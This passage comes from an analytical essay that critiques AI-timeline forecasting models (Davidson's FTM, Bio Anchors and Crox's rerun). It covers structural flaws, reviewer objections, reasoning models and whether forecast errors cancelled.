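With Davidson's values, T = 10^36 and G = 10^4, the requirement for 5 percent automation is 10^30.6 FLOP. If the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but 20 percent automation is as hard as before, T becomes 10^39, G becomes 10^7, and the requirement for 5 percent falls to 10^29.5 FLOP. In the model, making hard tasks such as surgery harder to automate therefore makes easy tasks such as data entry easier to automate. Wake-up then arrives about two and a half years earlier, with no real-world reason for the change. The fault is in the model's structure, though a programmer could fix it in a few lines. It matters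 most to people who explore the model by changing one input at a time.

The FTM's early reviewer also noticed that Davidson averaged all his sources of evidence on the size of the gap, although several of them, such as the comparison of human brain sizes, give only a lower limit. The gap must be at least as large as the highest of these limits, so averaging makes the estimate too small. The reviewer therefore expected a slower transition than the FTM gives, if a model of this kind applied at all.

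### Data, run length and reasoning models

Neither model includes training data or the length of training runs. Leaving out run length did no harm, since the spending figures already cover it. Developers have so far found or generated enough data, and the gains from better data show up as algorithmic progress. If developers run short of data, the models would have to represent the resulting slowdown as slower algorithmic progress, even though algorithms didn't cause it, and a forecaster who looked only at the rate of algorithmic progress would not predict it.

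The reviewer also doubted that gains from hardware and software can simply be multiplied, since the transformer's advantage grew with computation. Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would add another factor of about 150 for one such invention and several million for three. These figures are illustrations at best, because they extend one experiment over twelve orders of magnitude and assume that more inventions like the transformer remain to be found. But they do show that assuming a faster constant rate of software progress might be the wrong correction.

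The same reviewer partly anticipated reasoning models, writing that they would not be shocked if a new "chain of thought" trick or an advance in design pushed AI over the finish line within a few years. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer thought this was a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture. The reviewer also wanted Davidson to turn on the part of the FTM that lets extra computation when an AI is used make up for a smaller training run.

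Progress sped up after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but AI has not reached the forecast endpoint. Yudkowsky's defender argues that reasoning was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because it altered how computation turns into ability. Alexander considers it a change in the trend that is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. At measured growth, that is roughly one year of progress, which supports Alexander on the size of the change. Yudkowsky's defender is right about the kind of change, because a model fitted to training runs could not predict when the gain would come or how much computation each answer would use. The FTM's trade-off between training and use describes the change only after the fact. One surprise of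 this size in six years has little effect on the accuracy of a forecast for 2043, but several would make a forecast for 2030 much less accurate.

### The part that no rerun has tested

Correcting the inputs does very little to settle Davidson's main question, which was how quickly AI would go from 20 to 100 percent automation. In Crox's rerun, software becomes six to seven orders of magnitude more efficient in the two years around full automation, and hardware about four. The reviewer objected that such explosive growth requires the delay between a discovery and its use to shrink towards zero. In the FTM, new hardware has a delay of one year and new AI systems have none.

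If a new generation of AI takes three months to train and deploy, there is time for eight generations in two years. To gain 6.5 orders of magnitude, each would have to be roughly six or seven times as efficient as the last. That may be possible, particularly if developers learn to improve models without retraining them, but it is a much stronger claim than it appears from the smooth curve. The gain needed from each generation would be smaller if generations came faster, and larger if ordinary testing delays slowed them down.

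Alexander is mostly right about the supply of computation. Multiplying spending, hardware and algorithms was a sensible way to track progress, and wrong numbers explain most of the error up to 2026. He is wrong to blame a single number, though, and the rule for investment was a mistake in the model itself. Yudkowsky's objection is still correct for the step from computation to automated work. The models need a function that nobody has measured, and Crox's version of it combines one judgment about 2024 with Davidson's guess about everything after. The feedback near full automation has not been tested at all.

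### Whether errors cancelled

Cotra's errors about cost and price offset each other in her forecast of the size of the largest training run of 2025. Whether the errors in the forecast dates also cancel depends on what happens next. If AI automates all cognitive work around 2030, Davidson's forecast growth was too slow and his requirement too high, and both errors made his date too late.

Suppose instead that full automation comes in 2043, his median date. If effective compute grows 12x a year until 2030 and 2.5x a year after that, the toy model reaches about 2 × 10^38 FLOP by then. The requirement would have been more than a hundred times his best guess, and his date would have been right because two large errors offset each other. Political or practical obstacles could also delay automation until 2043 with no error in the requirement, and people who saw only the date would probably praise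 the model either way.

This is also the problem with treating 2030 as a confirmation. Alexander notes that the corrected model agrees with the current mood, but Crox and the people whose opinions make up that mood had been looking at the same chips, benchmarks and systems of late 2024. Two estimates that share their evidence will tend to agree even if that evidence is misleading. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Kokotajlo's use of Bio Anchors, asking why not admit that the intuition comes first if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembers it, working through the inputs had changed his intuitions, though other users may have chosen inputs to fit theirs.

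The reviewer had suggested better tests before Davidson's report came out. One was to start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicted the next ten years, though Davidson already knew what had happened in those years when he chose his inputs. Another was to pick out surprising predictions that would come due by about 2027. In Crox's rerun, for example, AI takes over a growing share of research in 2026 and 2027, but the overall pace of progress barely changes until 2028, when AI does more than 80 percent of research tasks and progress accelerates sharply. A large speed-up from automated research well before that point would be evidence against the bottlenecks the model assumes, even if full automation then arrived on schedule.
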